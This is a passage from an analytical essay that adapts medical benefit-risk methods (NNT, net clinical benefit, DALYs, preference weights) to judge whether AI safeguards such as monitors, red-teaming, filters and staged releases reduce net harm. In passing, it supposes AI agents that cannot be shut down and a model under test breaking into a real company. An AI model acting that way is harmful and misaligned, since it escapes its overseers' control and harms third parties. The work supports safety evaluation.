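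The trend is more believable than the levels. OpenAI measured its models' replies on especially challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues also applied OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may behave differently. A bad reply does not necessarily harm anyone, so the figures don't measure how many people came to harm. They also don't measure how many people got help from a chatbot that they would not have found elsewhere.

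The method works poorly for deliberate attacks. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failures go unreported. This is a serious gap for AI safety because safety measures often target misuse. Each of the three measures also needs its own denominator. For red-teaming it is the number of evaluation runs, for monitoring the number of actions the monitor reads, and for a staged release the number of attackers and defenders with access.

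### People who are exposed without using AI

User numbers are a convenient denominator because companies already have them, but they leave out people who are exposed to AI without using it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from air pollution research. Personal exposure is a person's deliberate use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure comes from AI in the surrounding institutions and media, such as when an AI system decides the insurance claim of someone who has never used a chatbot.

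All three safety measures can expose people who don't use the model. A monitor can expose the medical records of patients who have no account with the company that runs it. When a model under test breaks into a real company, that company's staff may never have heard of the test. A staged release can affect every customer of a business whose software hasn't been fixed yet. An analyst who counts only the model's users would miss most of these people.

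Personal exposure also varies widely. Parikh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,163 American adults in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. But 73% of those who had not finished high school rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of graduates. Parikh and colleagues say that studying AI's health effects through company usage data is like studying smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes.

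So far, "AI epidemiology" consists mostly of proposals. Parikh and colleagues set out a research agenda, including a design for a study of chatbot use and depression among teenagers, but they measure no health effects. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes recording each professional's exchange with an AI system in eight standard fields. An AI judge would score the advice on whether it follows the relevant policy and evidence, and researchers could later compare the scores with what happened to patients or customers.

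In a small test of this proposal, the judge scored 57 treatment plans for 19 fictional rheumatology patients twice. It gave the same policy score 84% of the time and the same evidence score 81% of the time. Its ratings of the potential seriousness of an error matched in 88% of cases, but agreement after allowing for chance was only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That can happen when nearly every case gets the same rating, so the test provides little evidence about whether the judge can tell serious cases from minor ones. The scores could also be consistent but wrong, and nobody has yet shown that they predict real harm.

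### Spillovers and new settings

Most simple comparisons assume that treating one person doesn't affect another. Epidemiologists call a violation of this assumption interference, and vaccines are the standard example. Tran Kiem and colleagues estimated that France would have 38,100 COVID hospital admissions over the period if all adults could get Vaxzevria, and 42,400 if only people aged 55 and over could. The 4,300 additional admissions would include older people infected by younger ones who had to wait longer for a vaccine. Vaccinating younger people therefore partly benefited older people, while the younger people bore the clot risk. Gonzalez Dorta and colleagues left out this indirect protection, so they probably understated the benefit.

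In AI, interference can make a comparison between groups overstate or understate a measure's benefit. Suppose two groups of companies each suffer 10 attacks a year, and one group gets a new defence. If attackers move on to easier targets, the protected group might suffer 4 attacks and the other 16. The defence would appear to prevent 75% of attacks, but the total would still be 20. If the protected companies instead publish repairs that everyone can use, the groups might suffer 4 and 7 attacks. The defence would then appear to prevent only 43% of attacks, although attacks on the protected group would have fallen by 60% and the other group would also suffer fewer. An analyst needs the total across both groups to tell these cases apart.

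Overall rates also transfer badly between settings. The AstraZeneca vaccine's overall effect in one town is a poor guide to its effect in another with a different mix of ages, but the rates for each age group can be reweighted to match the new town. In a town where 90% of those vaccinated are in their twenties and 10% are in their sixties, at the low infection rate, the vaccine prevents 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 14.1 ≈ 2.1 admissions per 100,000 and causes about 1.0 clots. It helps the town as a whole even though it slightly harms people in their twenties as a group.

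Reweighting works only if the rates within each group stay the same, and for AI they often don't. Parikh and colleagues note that a chatbot adapts to each user and that its developer can change it between measurements. Two people who use a chatbot daily may therefore receive quite different treatments. A monitor's false-alarm rate among programmers could be a poor guide to its rate among nurses, and the programmers' rate may itself be out of date after the next model update.

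### Risk compensation

A safety measure can also change the amount of exposure. If a monitor halves the harm per task, but the company then gives its AI agents three times as many tasks, total harm rises by half. People who feel safer may take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. The extra tasks may be well worth having, but an analyst who assumes constant use will count a reduction in harm that never happens.

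The classic evidence comes from cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to mandatory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which offset most or all of the lives saved and shifted some of the danger to pedestrians. Later studies of NASCAR also found strong compensation, but racing drivers are a special case because they are paid to trade safety for speed.

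Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found contrary evidence on ordinary roads in a 2003 study of seat-belt laws across the United States. If belts made drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but the study found no significant increase. Belt use reduced traffic deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated. Compensation therefore seems to depend on the setting. It is likely to be larger when people notice the added safety and gain a lot by taking more risk.

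An AI developer could fit that description. Training models on human feedback made them more reliable, for example, and may have made companies more willing to release capable ones. Suppose a developer chooses a level of capability *C* after seeing how much safety work *S* others have done, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*). The developer values a catastrophe at zero, life without advanced AI at 1, and life with it at 1 + *C*. It maximises

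(1 + *C*) × e^(−*C*/*S*),

which gives *C* = *S* − 1 once *S* is above 1. The next table also shows what happens if extra capability stops being useful at *C* = 3.

| Safety work *S* | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, no limit on *C* | Chance if *C* stops at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 38% | 90% |

If there is no limit to how much capability is useful, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because the developer uses that work to justify building something more powerful. If there is a limit, safety work first raises the risk and then lowers it. Aviation probably followed the second pattern. Almost nobody would fly if aircraft still crashed as often as the first prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular, while later ones made each flight much safer.

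These results apply only when safety concerns are what hold the developer back. If computing power or competition sets the level of capability, extra safety work reduces risk without any offset. A developer that mistakes a weak safeguard for a strong one can also take on extra risk with little protection. No equivalent of the seat-belt study seems to exist for AI developers. A useful start would be to record which releases or permissions a developer approved because a safeguard was in place, and what it would have done otherwise.

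### The "climb to Armageddon" argument

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could increase danger even if nobody responds to them by taking more risks. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would improve her grip and let her climb higher, so her fall would be worse. It is kinder to refuse. AI safety, they suggest, may be like the chalk, because it postpones failure while the systems become more powerful. The argument has four premises:

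1. AI will fail at some point, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome for the world.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and they ask readers which premise they would give up. They exempt safety measures that do not make the thing being made safe more dangerous over time, such as sterilising surgical instruments.

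Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. In one, optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safeguards rely on fallible people and institutions, that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that danger will sometimes get ahead of safety even if the two are evenly matched.

Mitigation, which means limiting the damage when a failure comes, challenges the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues accept that it can help, but think it runs into the same limits and can also spread out the timing of failures. This spread increases the expected damage if damage grows faster the longer failure is delayed. For example, if damage equals the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15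 gives an average of (25 + 225)/2 = 125. They concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit their damage, as handholds would for the climber, and that these could be a great idea.

The third reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. People may learn from a failure, AI may do enough good to outweigh it, or worse disasters may be coming anyway. They illustrate the last possibility with a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town and then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but fewer people die. They accept that saving the village is right in that case, but reply that AI is less predictable and that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

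The argument is weakest here because the climber stops after her fall, but AI development could continue after a disaster that killed 10,000 people. Suppose there would be ten disasters that kill 10,000 people each without safety measures, and two that kill 40,000 each with them. The first disaster is four times as deadly with the safety measures, but total deaths fall from 100,000 to 80,000. If each of the two disasters killed 60,000 people instead, the total would rise to 120,000. Whether the measures reduce total deaths therefore depends on both the number of disasters and their size. Cappelen and colleagues dismiss the benefit of fewer disasters because the next one would be worse, but that doesn't settle which effect is larger.

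An early disaster would be worth allowing only if it prevented worse ones, presumably because people would respond by stopping or taking more care. But Cappelen and colleagues argue, in reply to the holists, that people and institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. If that is right, they would not learn enough from a small disaster either, and there is little reason to allow one.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the first premise. If failure is certain without a safeguard and has a 40% chance with it, the safeguard lowers expected deaths unless it makes a failure at least 2.5 times as deadly. Certainty may be a reasonable assumption over an unlimited future, but a developer choosing a safeguard for the next few years needs the probability of failure over those years.

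The argument is strongest against measures that suppress small failures but do nothing about large ones. For instance, a developer might see a filter block a model's minor errors and conclude that the model can safely run a power grid. To judge the filter, the developer would need to know how the model behaves when the filter fails, and how much more authority the model would have by then.

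## Netting benefits and harms on one scale

Once an analyst has a rate for each harm, the remaining work is mostly arithmetic. Mt-Isa, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Review of methodologies for benefit and risk assessment of medication*, counted 47 approaches to comparing a medicine's benefits with its risks. The four below cover most needs and differ mainly in how much data and judgement they require.

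### Number needed to treat and number needed to harm

The number needed to treat (NNT) is how many people must get a treatment, over a stated period, for one of them to avoid a bad outcome. The number needed to harm (NNH) is how many must get it for one to suffer a side effect:

NNT = 1 ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)

NNH = 1 ÷ (*q*₁ − *q*₀)

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of the target harm without and with the treatment, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the corresponding chances of the side effect. The method needs only these four absolute risks. In an example from *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, the drug dutasteride lowered the chance of prostate cancer over four years by 5.1 percentage points, so the NNT is 1 ÷ 0.051, or about 20.

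For people with atrial fibrillation who have never had a stroke, TheNNT's *Oral anticoagulants in non-valvular atrial fibrillation for primary stroke prevention* reports that blood thinners prevent one stroke for every 25 people treated (the NNT). They cause one bleed for every 25 people treated and one bleed inside the skull for every 384 (the NNHs). Blood thinners therefore prevent about 384 ÷ 25 ≈ 15 strokes for each bleed inside the skull that they cause. If these were the only two outcomes, treatment would help anyone who considers a bleed inside the skull less than 15 times as bad as a stroke.

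According to *Number needed to treat (NNT) in clinical literature*, an NNT depends not only on the treatment but also on the alternative treatment, the patients' baseline risk, the period and the choice of outcome. A drug that halves a risk has an NNT of 20 if the risk is 10%, and 200 if it is 1%. An NNT is easy to misuse because it looks like a fixed property of the treatment.

The NNT is also hard to interpret when the effect is small. If a treatment makes no difference, the formula divides by zero. If the data are compatible with anything from a two-percentage-point reduction in risk to a one-point increase, the result could be an NNT of 50, an NNH of 100 or any larger number of either kind. *Strengths and pitfalls of NNT and NNH in early breast cancer* warns against interpreting a single figure in such cases. Estimates for AI safety measures will often be this uncertain because they are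 based on only a handful of incidents. It is safer to calculate with differences in risk and convert to an NNT only when explaining the result.

### Incremental net benefit

Health economists often need to know whether a treatment's extra benefit is worth its extra cost. They calculate

incremental net benefit = *λ* × Δ*e* − Δ*c*,

where Δ*e* is the extra health the treatment produces compared with the alternative, Δ*c* is its extra cost, and *λ* is the most the decision-maker would pay for one unit of health. If a drug adds 0.2 years of healthy life, costs an extra £3,000 and *λ* is £20,000 a year, the result is £4,000 − £3,000 = £1,000, which favours the drug. At a *λ* of £10,000 it would be −£1,000. As *Bayesian Variable Selection in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* points out, the data on costs and effects don't reveal *λ*, so analysts have to repeat the calculation for different values.

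A money cost isn't a countervailing risk, so this formula answers a later question: whether a safety measure that lowers net risk is worth its budget. For net risk itself, the closer relative is the incremental net health benefit,

Δ*B* − Δ*R*,

where Δ*B* is the extra benefit and Δ*R* the extra harm, both in the same unit of health. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a score for its quality, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. The analyst therefore needs to know how long people spend in each state of health, and how good or bad each state is.

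### Net clinical benefit and the warfarin study

Net clinical benefit works with events and gives each kind of event its own weight. Totton, Waddingham and colleagues (2024), in *A proposal for using benefit-risk methods*, give the general form:

net clinical benefit = Σ *w* × *p* (over benefits) − Σ *w* × *p* (over harms),

where *p* is the probability of an outcome and *w* is its weight. A positive result means that the treatment helps, so the sign is the opposite of net risk.

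The best-known application is to warfarin, the older blood thinner. Singer, Chang and colleagues (2009), in *The net clinical benefit of warfarin anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation*, followed 13,559 adults in a health plan from 1996 to 2003, for more than 66,000 person-years. They defined

net clinical benefit = (*S*₀ − *S*₁) − *w* × (*H*₁ − *H*₀).

*S*₀ and *S*₁ are the yearly rates of strokes and other clot blockages without and with warfarin, *H*₀ and *H*₁ are the corresponding rates of bleeding inside the skull, and *w* is the weight given to the harm of such a bleed relative to a stroke. Singer and colleagues set *w* at 1.5 because these bleeds tend to do more damage. Choosing the weight is a value judgement as well as a medical one.

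Crawford (2009), in *New Data on Warfarin Therapy for Atrial Fibrillation*, reports the raw rates. Clot events occurred in 2.1% of patients a year without warfarin and 1.3% with it, and brain bleeds in 0.32% and 0.58%. That gives

(2.1 − 1.3) − 1.5 × (0.58 − 0.32) = 0.80 − 0.39 = 0.41 per 100 patients a year.

After adjusting for differences between patients, Singer and colleagues got 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.87. Adjusting probably raised the figure because patients on warfarin tended to have more risk factors for stroke, which had made the drug look less effective than it was. A bias in the other direction may remain. Crawford notes that doctors probably avoided giving warfarin to patients likely to bleed, which would make the drug look safer than it is.

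The net benefit varied widely around this average. Singer and colleagues scored stroke risk by giving one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, older age and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke. The net benefit was essentially zero for patients who scored 0 or 1, but 2.22 per 100 patients a year for those who scored 4 to 6 and 2.34 for people aged 85 or over. High scorers had far more strokes to prevent, while their extra risk of a brain bleed from warfarin was only slightly higher.

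Azoulay, Dell'Aniello and colleagues (2012), in *A net clinical benefit analysis of warfarin and aspirin on stroke*, repeated the exercise with 70,766 British patients. They estimated that warfarin multiplied the stroke rate by 0.65 and the brain bleed rate by 1.29, and applied these ratios to overall yearly rates of 2.00% and 0.25%. Warfarin therefore prevented 2.00 × 0.35 = 0.70 strokes and caused 0.25 × 0.29 ≈ 0.07 brain bleeds per 100 patients a year. The overall rates include patients already taking warfarin, so the method probably understates the benefit slightly.

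The next table shows the result with other weights. Its last column covers patients whose blood tests showed their dose was thinning the blood too much. All figures except the break-even weights are per 100 patients per year.

| Harm weight of a brain bleed | Singer and colleagues, raw rates | Azoulay and colleagues, all warfarin users | Azoulay and colleagues, blood too thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
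| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.59 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.56 | −0.77 |
| Break-even weight | 3.1 | about 10 | 0.6 |

For warfarin users as a whole, the conclusion is the same at any weight between 1 and 2. Someone who considers a brain bleed four times as bad as a stroke would find a net harm in the first column and a net benefit in the second. When the blood is too thin, warfarin does more harm than good at all three weights, although the confidence interval excludes zero only at a weight of 2.

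The choice of weight can also affect the result less than the statistical analysis does. Neurology Reviews' *Elderly Patients With Atrial Fibrillation and High Risk of Stroke* (2008) reports Singer's conference finding that, among patients with an earlier stroke, warfarin prevented 3.96 clot events and caused 0.27 brain bleeds per 100 patients a year. Raising the weight on bleeds from 1 to 1.5 lowers the net benefit from 3.69 to 3.56, but the adjusted figure in the 2009 paper was 2.48.

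In other cases, the conclusion depends on the weight. For Johner and Gencer's patients, whose atrial fibrillation is detected only by an implanted device, treatment prevents 3 strokes for every 7 major bleeds it causes. The break-even weight is 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.43, so treatment helps on balance only if a typical major bleed is less than 0.43 times as bad as a stroke. That view is defensible because many major bleeds are outside the skull, but patients could reasonably disagree.

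### Disability-adjusted life years

A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is a year of healthy life lost. Each kind of harm contributes

DALYs = *N* × *L* + *C* × *D* × *T*,

where *N* is the number of deaths, *L* the years of life each death takes away, *C* the number of people who survive with an illness or injury, *T* how long it lasts, and *D* a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). This is the most demanding of the four methods because it replaces one overall weight with several estimates for every outcome.

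As an invented example, suppose strokes kill 25% of patients and brain bleeds kill 60%, each death takes away 8 years of life, and survivors live 8 years with a disability weight of 0.3. The average stroke then causes 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 DALYs, and the average brain bleed causes 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 8 ≈ 5.8. A brain bleed therefore counts about 1.5 times as much as a stroke. Someone who disagrees with that ratio can say which input seems wrong.

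DALYs are useful when the harm a measure reduces is very different from the harm it creates. Waterworks use ozone to kill *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that infects the gut, but ozone also produces bromate, which may cause kidney cancer. *A risk assessment case study in the suburbs of Paris* compared four ozone doses at each of two water temperatures. The total burden fell sharply once the plant used ozone, then rose slightly at higher doses. It was lowest at 1.5 milligrams per litre in warm water and 2.5 in cold water, but both doses produced more bromate than the law allows. A limit on one harm can therefore rule out the dose that does the least harm overall. Many AI safeguards have a comparable setting, such as the length of a delay or the strictness of a filter, and an analyst should calculate net risk at several values of it.

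Few AI harms fit the current DALY formula. A fatal accident fits, but a stolen database or a week without access to a hospital's records has no standard disability weight.

### The general formula for an AI safety measure

Net clinical benefit is the best model for AI, since it works with any event that an analyst can count and weight. With exposure written out, and the sign reversed to match the definition of net risk, it becomes

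net risk = Σ *E* × Δ*r* × *w*.

The sum runs over every harm on the list. For each harm, *E* is the exposure, *w* is the weight, and Δ*r* = *r*₁ − *r*₀ is the incidence rate with the measure minus the rate under the counterfactual baseline. Δ*r* is negative for the target risk and positive for a countervailing risk. For 1,000 patients taking warfarin for a year, Singer and colleagues' raw rates give 1,000 × (−0.8%) × 1 + 1,000 × 0.26% × 1.5 = −4.1, or the equivalent of about four fewer strokes.

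Suppose a company makes its AI agents back up files before deleting them. This reduces data loss, but thieves can steal the backups. The agents perform 2 million tasks a year. The rule cuts serious data losses from 50 to 10 per million tasks and raises leaks from 1 to 4 per million. The company considers a leak five times as bad as a loss.

- Data losses: 2 × (10 − 50) × 1 = −80
- Leaks: 2 × (4 − 1) × 5 = +30
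- Net risk: −50, so the rule helps

The break-even weight is 80 ÷ 6 ≈ 13. The formula assumes that the rule doesn't change how much the company uses its agents. If it does, the analyst has to use

net risk = Σ (*E*₁ × *r*₁ − *E*₀ × *r*₀) × *w*,

where *E*₁ and *E*₀ are the exposures with and without the measure. If risk compensation leads the company to double the agents' work to 4 million tasks, losses fall from 100 to 40, but leaks rise from 2 to 16. Net risk is then −60 + 14 × 5 = +10. Each task is safer, but the company's data is slightly less safe overall.

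For current AI systems, developers can observe some of these terms and not others.

| Term | What a developer can observe now | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, *E* | Evaluation runs, actions a monitor reads, accounts with access | The number of attackers, and most people whom the model affects without their using it |
| Rate with the measure, *r*₁ | Logged incidents and confirmed false alarms | Attacks, leaks and misbehaviour that nobody detects |
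| Rate without it, *r*₀ | Earlier rates, or rates in a comparison group if one exists | What would have happened if everyone gets the measure at once |
| Harm weight, *w* | What people say or do when they have to choose between harms | A correct value, because the weight is partly a moral judgement |

The baseline rate is usually the biggest gap. About half of Singer and colleagues' patients were taking warfarin when the study began, which left many others for comparison. AI developers tend to apply a safeguard to every user on the same day. They could often create a comparison group by introducing it to randomly chosen users first, if the delay isn't too dangerous for the rest. This would work for common harms such as lost files, but not for a harm that has never happened or for attackers who can switch groups.

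A catastrophe that has never happened has an enormous weight and an unknown rate. If its weight is a million, a change of one in a million in its yearly probability changes the total by one unit, and no developer can measure a change that small. The least certain term can therefore determine the total. An analyst should give a subtotal for the harms with usable data and show the catastrophic term separately, as a range.

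### How a net figure can mislead

**Mixing relative and absolute risks.** Azoulay and colleagues found that warfarin cut strokes by 35% and raised brain bleeds by 29%. Strokes were eight times as common as brain bleeds, so the absolute figures show a clear benefit. Putting the percentages into the formula instead gives 35 − 1.5 × 29 = −8.5, which wrongly implies net harm. Benefit-risk ratios also leave out how common the outcomes are. A measure that prevents ten harms for each one it causes has the same ratio whether it prevents ten a day or ten a century, so Mt-Isa and colleagues recommend giving the ratio only alongside absolute rates. An AI developer might report that a filter stops 80% of attacks and blocks only 5% of harmless requests. If a million requests included 50 attacks, the filter would stop 40 attacks and block about 50,000 harmless requests.

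**Using unequal time horizons.** A trial of a blood pressure drug in 3,845 very elderly patients reported a number needed to treat of 94 to prevent one stroke over two years. Suissa (2015), in *The Number Needed to Treat*, shows that the correct figure is 63, which makes the benefit about 50% larger. Errors of this kind arise when researchers ignore that they followed some patients for longer than others.

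An AI safety measure, like the AstraZeneca vaccine, can cause harm at once while its benefit builds up over time. Suppose a round of red-teaming causes two break-ins during the test, and the resulting fixes prevent one every two months. The net change in break-ins is 2 − 0.5 = +1.5 after one month and 2 − 6 = −4 after a year. The one-year figure is fairer if the fixes last that long, but attackers may find a way around them or the developer may replace the model sooner. The calculation should count both harms and benefits until the benefit is likely to end.

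**Leaving out harms that are hard to measure.** An analyst who omits a harm in effect sets its rate to zero. The warfarin formula leaves out bleeding outside the brain. By TheNNT's figures, treating 10,000 people prevents 400 strokes and causes about 26 brain bleeds and, if the two counts don't overlap, 400 other bleeds. Counting each brain bleed as 1.5 strokes, the usual weight, the net benefit without the other bleeds is 400 − 39 = 361 strokes. It falls to 261 if each other bleed counts as a quarter of a stroke, and to about zero if each counts as 0.9. The omission is defensible for warfarin because brain bleeds are much more often fatal, but it still overstates the drug's net benefit.

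Medical trials tend to measure benefits better than harms. Totton and colleagues note that researchers design trials around the main benefit, so many are too small to provide much evidence about side effects. In a 2017 review they cite, only 579 of 996 trials discussed benefits and harms in a balanced way. For AI safety measures, the bias can go in either direction. Red-teaming leaves a record of a break-in but not of the disaster that the break-in helped to prevent. A monitor logs every attack it stops, but not the users who give up asking legitimate questions.

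*Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* advises analysts to choose the outcomes before they start, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient one. If an outcome has no data, the analyst can still work out how often it would have to occur to change the sign of the net result. In the backup example, another harm with the same weight as a leak would reverse the result if it occurred more than ten times a year.

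**Averaging over groups with opposite signs.** *Net clinical benefit of oral anticoagulants in Asian patients with atrial fibrillation* gives a net benefit of 0.52 for patients with a high stroke risk score who took any blood thinner, with 2.75 for women and −2.06 for men. If the overall result is a weighted average of the two, about 46% of these patients were men. With 60% men, the average would be −0.14, and the treatment would appear to do harm. Men did better than women at the lowest risk scores, so chance or unmeasured differences between patients may explain part of the gap, but even if the gap is smaller, the average of 0.52 describes neither group.

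An AI developer should publish the net figure for each group of users next to the total, because a change in its mix of users could turn a net benefit into a net harm, or the reverse, even if the safeguard stays the same.

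## Weighing harms that have no agreed common scale

The formula for net risk needs a weight for every harm on the list, and people may fail to agree on one for three reasons. The harms may come in different units, such as dollars and deaths. People may care about the same harms to different degrees. Or two harms may be incomparable, meaning that neither is worse than the other but they aren't equally bad either, in which case no correct weight exists.

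Different units are the mildest of these problems. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls two things incommensurable if no single unit can measure the value of both, and incomparable if no relation such as "better than" or "equally good" holds between them. Incommensurable things can still be easy to compare. For example, a death is obviously worse than a leaked password, though no natural unit measures both. But to calculate net risk, we also need to know how many leaked passwords are as bad as one death. Chang therefore considers cost-benefit analysis a crude rule of thumb at best when the values at stake have no common unit.

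Disagreement between people is a separate matter. Two patients may disagree about how bad a brain bleed is, but each gives it a definite weight, so an analyst can calculate a net risk for each. More data on bleeding won't make them agree. Their disagreement causes difficulty only if one decision has to cover both patients, which raises the question of who has the authority to choose the weight.

### Harms that cannot be ranked

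The best-known argument that some things cannot be ranked involves a choice between careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then any slight improvement to the legal career would make it the better one, and such an improvement doesn't seem to do that.

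The same test works for harms. Someone might be unable to say whether it is worse for an AI company to expose 10,000 users' private messages or to be unable for a day to shut down its AI agents. If the two were equally bad, exposing one more user's messages would make the leak the worse of the two. But even with that user added, most people probably still couldn't say which is worse.

Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. One career may be better, but the person may not know enough to tell. John Broome and others think that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so it may be neither true nor false that law is better than music. Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable. Chang argues that they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation in which neither is better and they aren't equally good.

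Chang's argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. A tiny difference between neighbours shouldn't make a comparison impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, although removing enough grains does. Chang had argued that her premise about tiny differences isn't vague in this way, but Elson thinks this defence fails.

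An analyst doesn't have to settle whether two harms are on a par or it is vague which is worse, because in either case no single weight is correct and it is more honest to use a range. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, rejects Joshua Gert's rule that one thing is better than another only if its whole range of values is higher. To see one problem with the rule, suppose a data leak is between 2 and 10 times as bad as a lost file. Five leaks are then as bad as 10 to 50 lost files, and six leaks as bad as 12 to 60. Because the ranges overlap, the rule implies that six leaks are no worse than five. The analyst can avoid this mistake by trying one weight at a time and applying it to every leak. If net risk is below zero at every weight in the range, the measure helps.

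If net risk changes sign within the range, adopting the measure and doing without it may both be reasonable. But a developer that keeps changing its mind can end up with a worse version of a safeguard it already had. It could replace the first safeguard with a second that is on a par with it, then replace the second with a slightly worse version of the first, and each swap would look acceptable. Broome answers that choosing the second safeguard over the first also means rejecting every worse version of the first, unless the developer disowns its earlier choice. A record of rejected options would help a developer follow this advice.

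### How medicine obtains weights

**Expert judgement.** The drug tamoxifen lowers the chance of breast cancer but raises the chance of strokes, blood clots and cancer of the womb lining. In *Weighing the risks and benefits of tamoxifen treatment for preventing breast cancer* (1999), Gail and colleagues tried to identify the women whom the drug helps on balance. They estimated how many of each event 10,000 women would have over five years with and without the drug, then multiplied each difference by a weight. Life-threatening events, including invasive breast cancer, cancer of the womb lining, strokes, clots in the lung and hip fractures, got a weight of 1. Non-invasive breast cancer and clots in the deep veins got 0.5, and everything else, including cataracts, got 0.

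In *A framework for organizing and selecting quantitative approaches for benefit-harm assessment*, Puhan, Singh and colleagues (2012) report results for a drug to prevent breast cancer. Among 10,000 45-year-old women who have a womb and a 4% chance of invasive breast cancer within five years, the drug prevents 299 breast cancers and causes 59 harmful events. After weighting, the net benefit is 196 events prevented. For black women in their fifties with the same cancer risk, the drug does more harm than good.

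The next table applies the same weights to figures from *Predicted Benefits and Harms of 5 Years of Tamoxifen Therapy*, published by AHRQ, a US health research agency. The table covers women who have a womb and one close relative with breast cancer, and uses the midpoint wherever AHRQ gives a range. All figures are weighted events per 1,000 women over five years.

| Age | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net risk |
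|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 9.75 | 4.75 | −5 |
| 55 | 16.25 | 20.25 | +4 |
| 65 | 23.25 | 40.5 | +17.25 |
| 75 | 34.75 | 62 | +27.25 |

The drug prevents more cancers in older women, but its harms grow faster with age.

This method assumes that experts know how bad each event is for a typical patient and that three levels of severity are enough. The weight of 0 is the most doubtful. In the main prevention trial, tamoxifen caused about five extra cataracts per 1,000 women a year, or 25 over five years. At a weight of 0.1, these would add 2.5 to net risk and halve the benefit at age 45, although the real effect at that age would be smaller because younger women get fewer cataracts. Patients who disagree with the experts can still use the index by substituting their own weights.

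Researchers can also infer weights with a discrete choice experiment. They ask patients to choose between imaginary treatments with different risks, then calculate which weights best explain the choices. In *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 such choices to each of 307 patients in China, Taiwan and South Korea. If a death has a weight of 1, the patients' choices implied weights of 0.36 for a severely disabling event, 0.25 for a mildly or moderately disabling one and 0.18 for one that leaves no disability.

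The method assumes that people understand the risks and, as *Quantifying benefit-risk preferences for new medicines in rare disease patients and caregivers* explains, that they value a treatment as a weighted sum of its features. Some of the resulting weights look too high. Events that leave no disability, which include minor bleeding, have 0.18 times the weight of a death, so five or six of them would be as bad as one death. Patients may have noticed which risks were higher without thinking much about how serious each one was. In a check where one treatment had better outcomes and was otherwise identical to the other, 13% chose the worse one. When the same choice came up twice, 29% gave inconsistent answers.

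The wording of a survey also affects the weights it produces. Quaife and Chiandet (2025), in *You've Been Framed*, asked 752 women to choose between contraceptives. Some read, for example, that 95% of users would not become pregnant in a year, and others that 5% would. The second wording raised the weight on effectiveness by 18%. Giving the risk over three years instead of one lowered that weight by 10%. An AI company that surveyed its users could therefore get different weights by describing a filter as stopping 95% of attacks or as missing 5%. A survey also provides no weight for a harm that it leaves out. *Attributes in stated preference elicitation studies on colorectal cancer screening* found that benefits and harms were missing from almost half of the choice tasks it reviewed.

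**Swing weighting.** *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe* notes that choice experiments can include only a few harms before they become too demanding. Multi-criteria decision analysis can handle more. Participants agree on a list of criteria, score each option on every criterion, weight the criteria and add up the results. The European Medicines Agency team considered this method one of only three comprehensive enough to express the whole balance of benefits and risks as a number.

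The usual way to set the weights is swing weighting, which *The application of multi-criteria decision analysis* found in 18 of 22 benefit-risk studies. Participants look at the worst and best plausible levels of each criterion and decide which improvement from worst to best matters most. They give that improvement, or "swing", 100 points and give the others fewer points in proportion to their importance.

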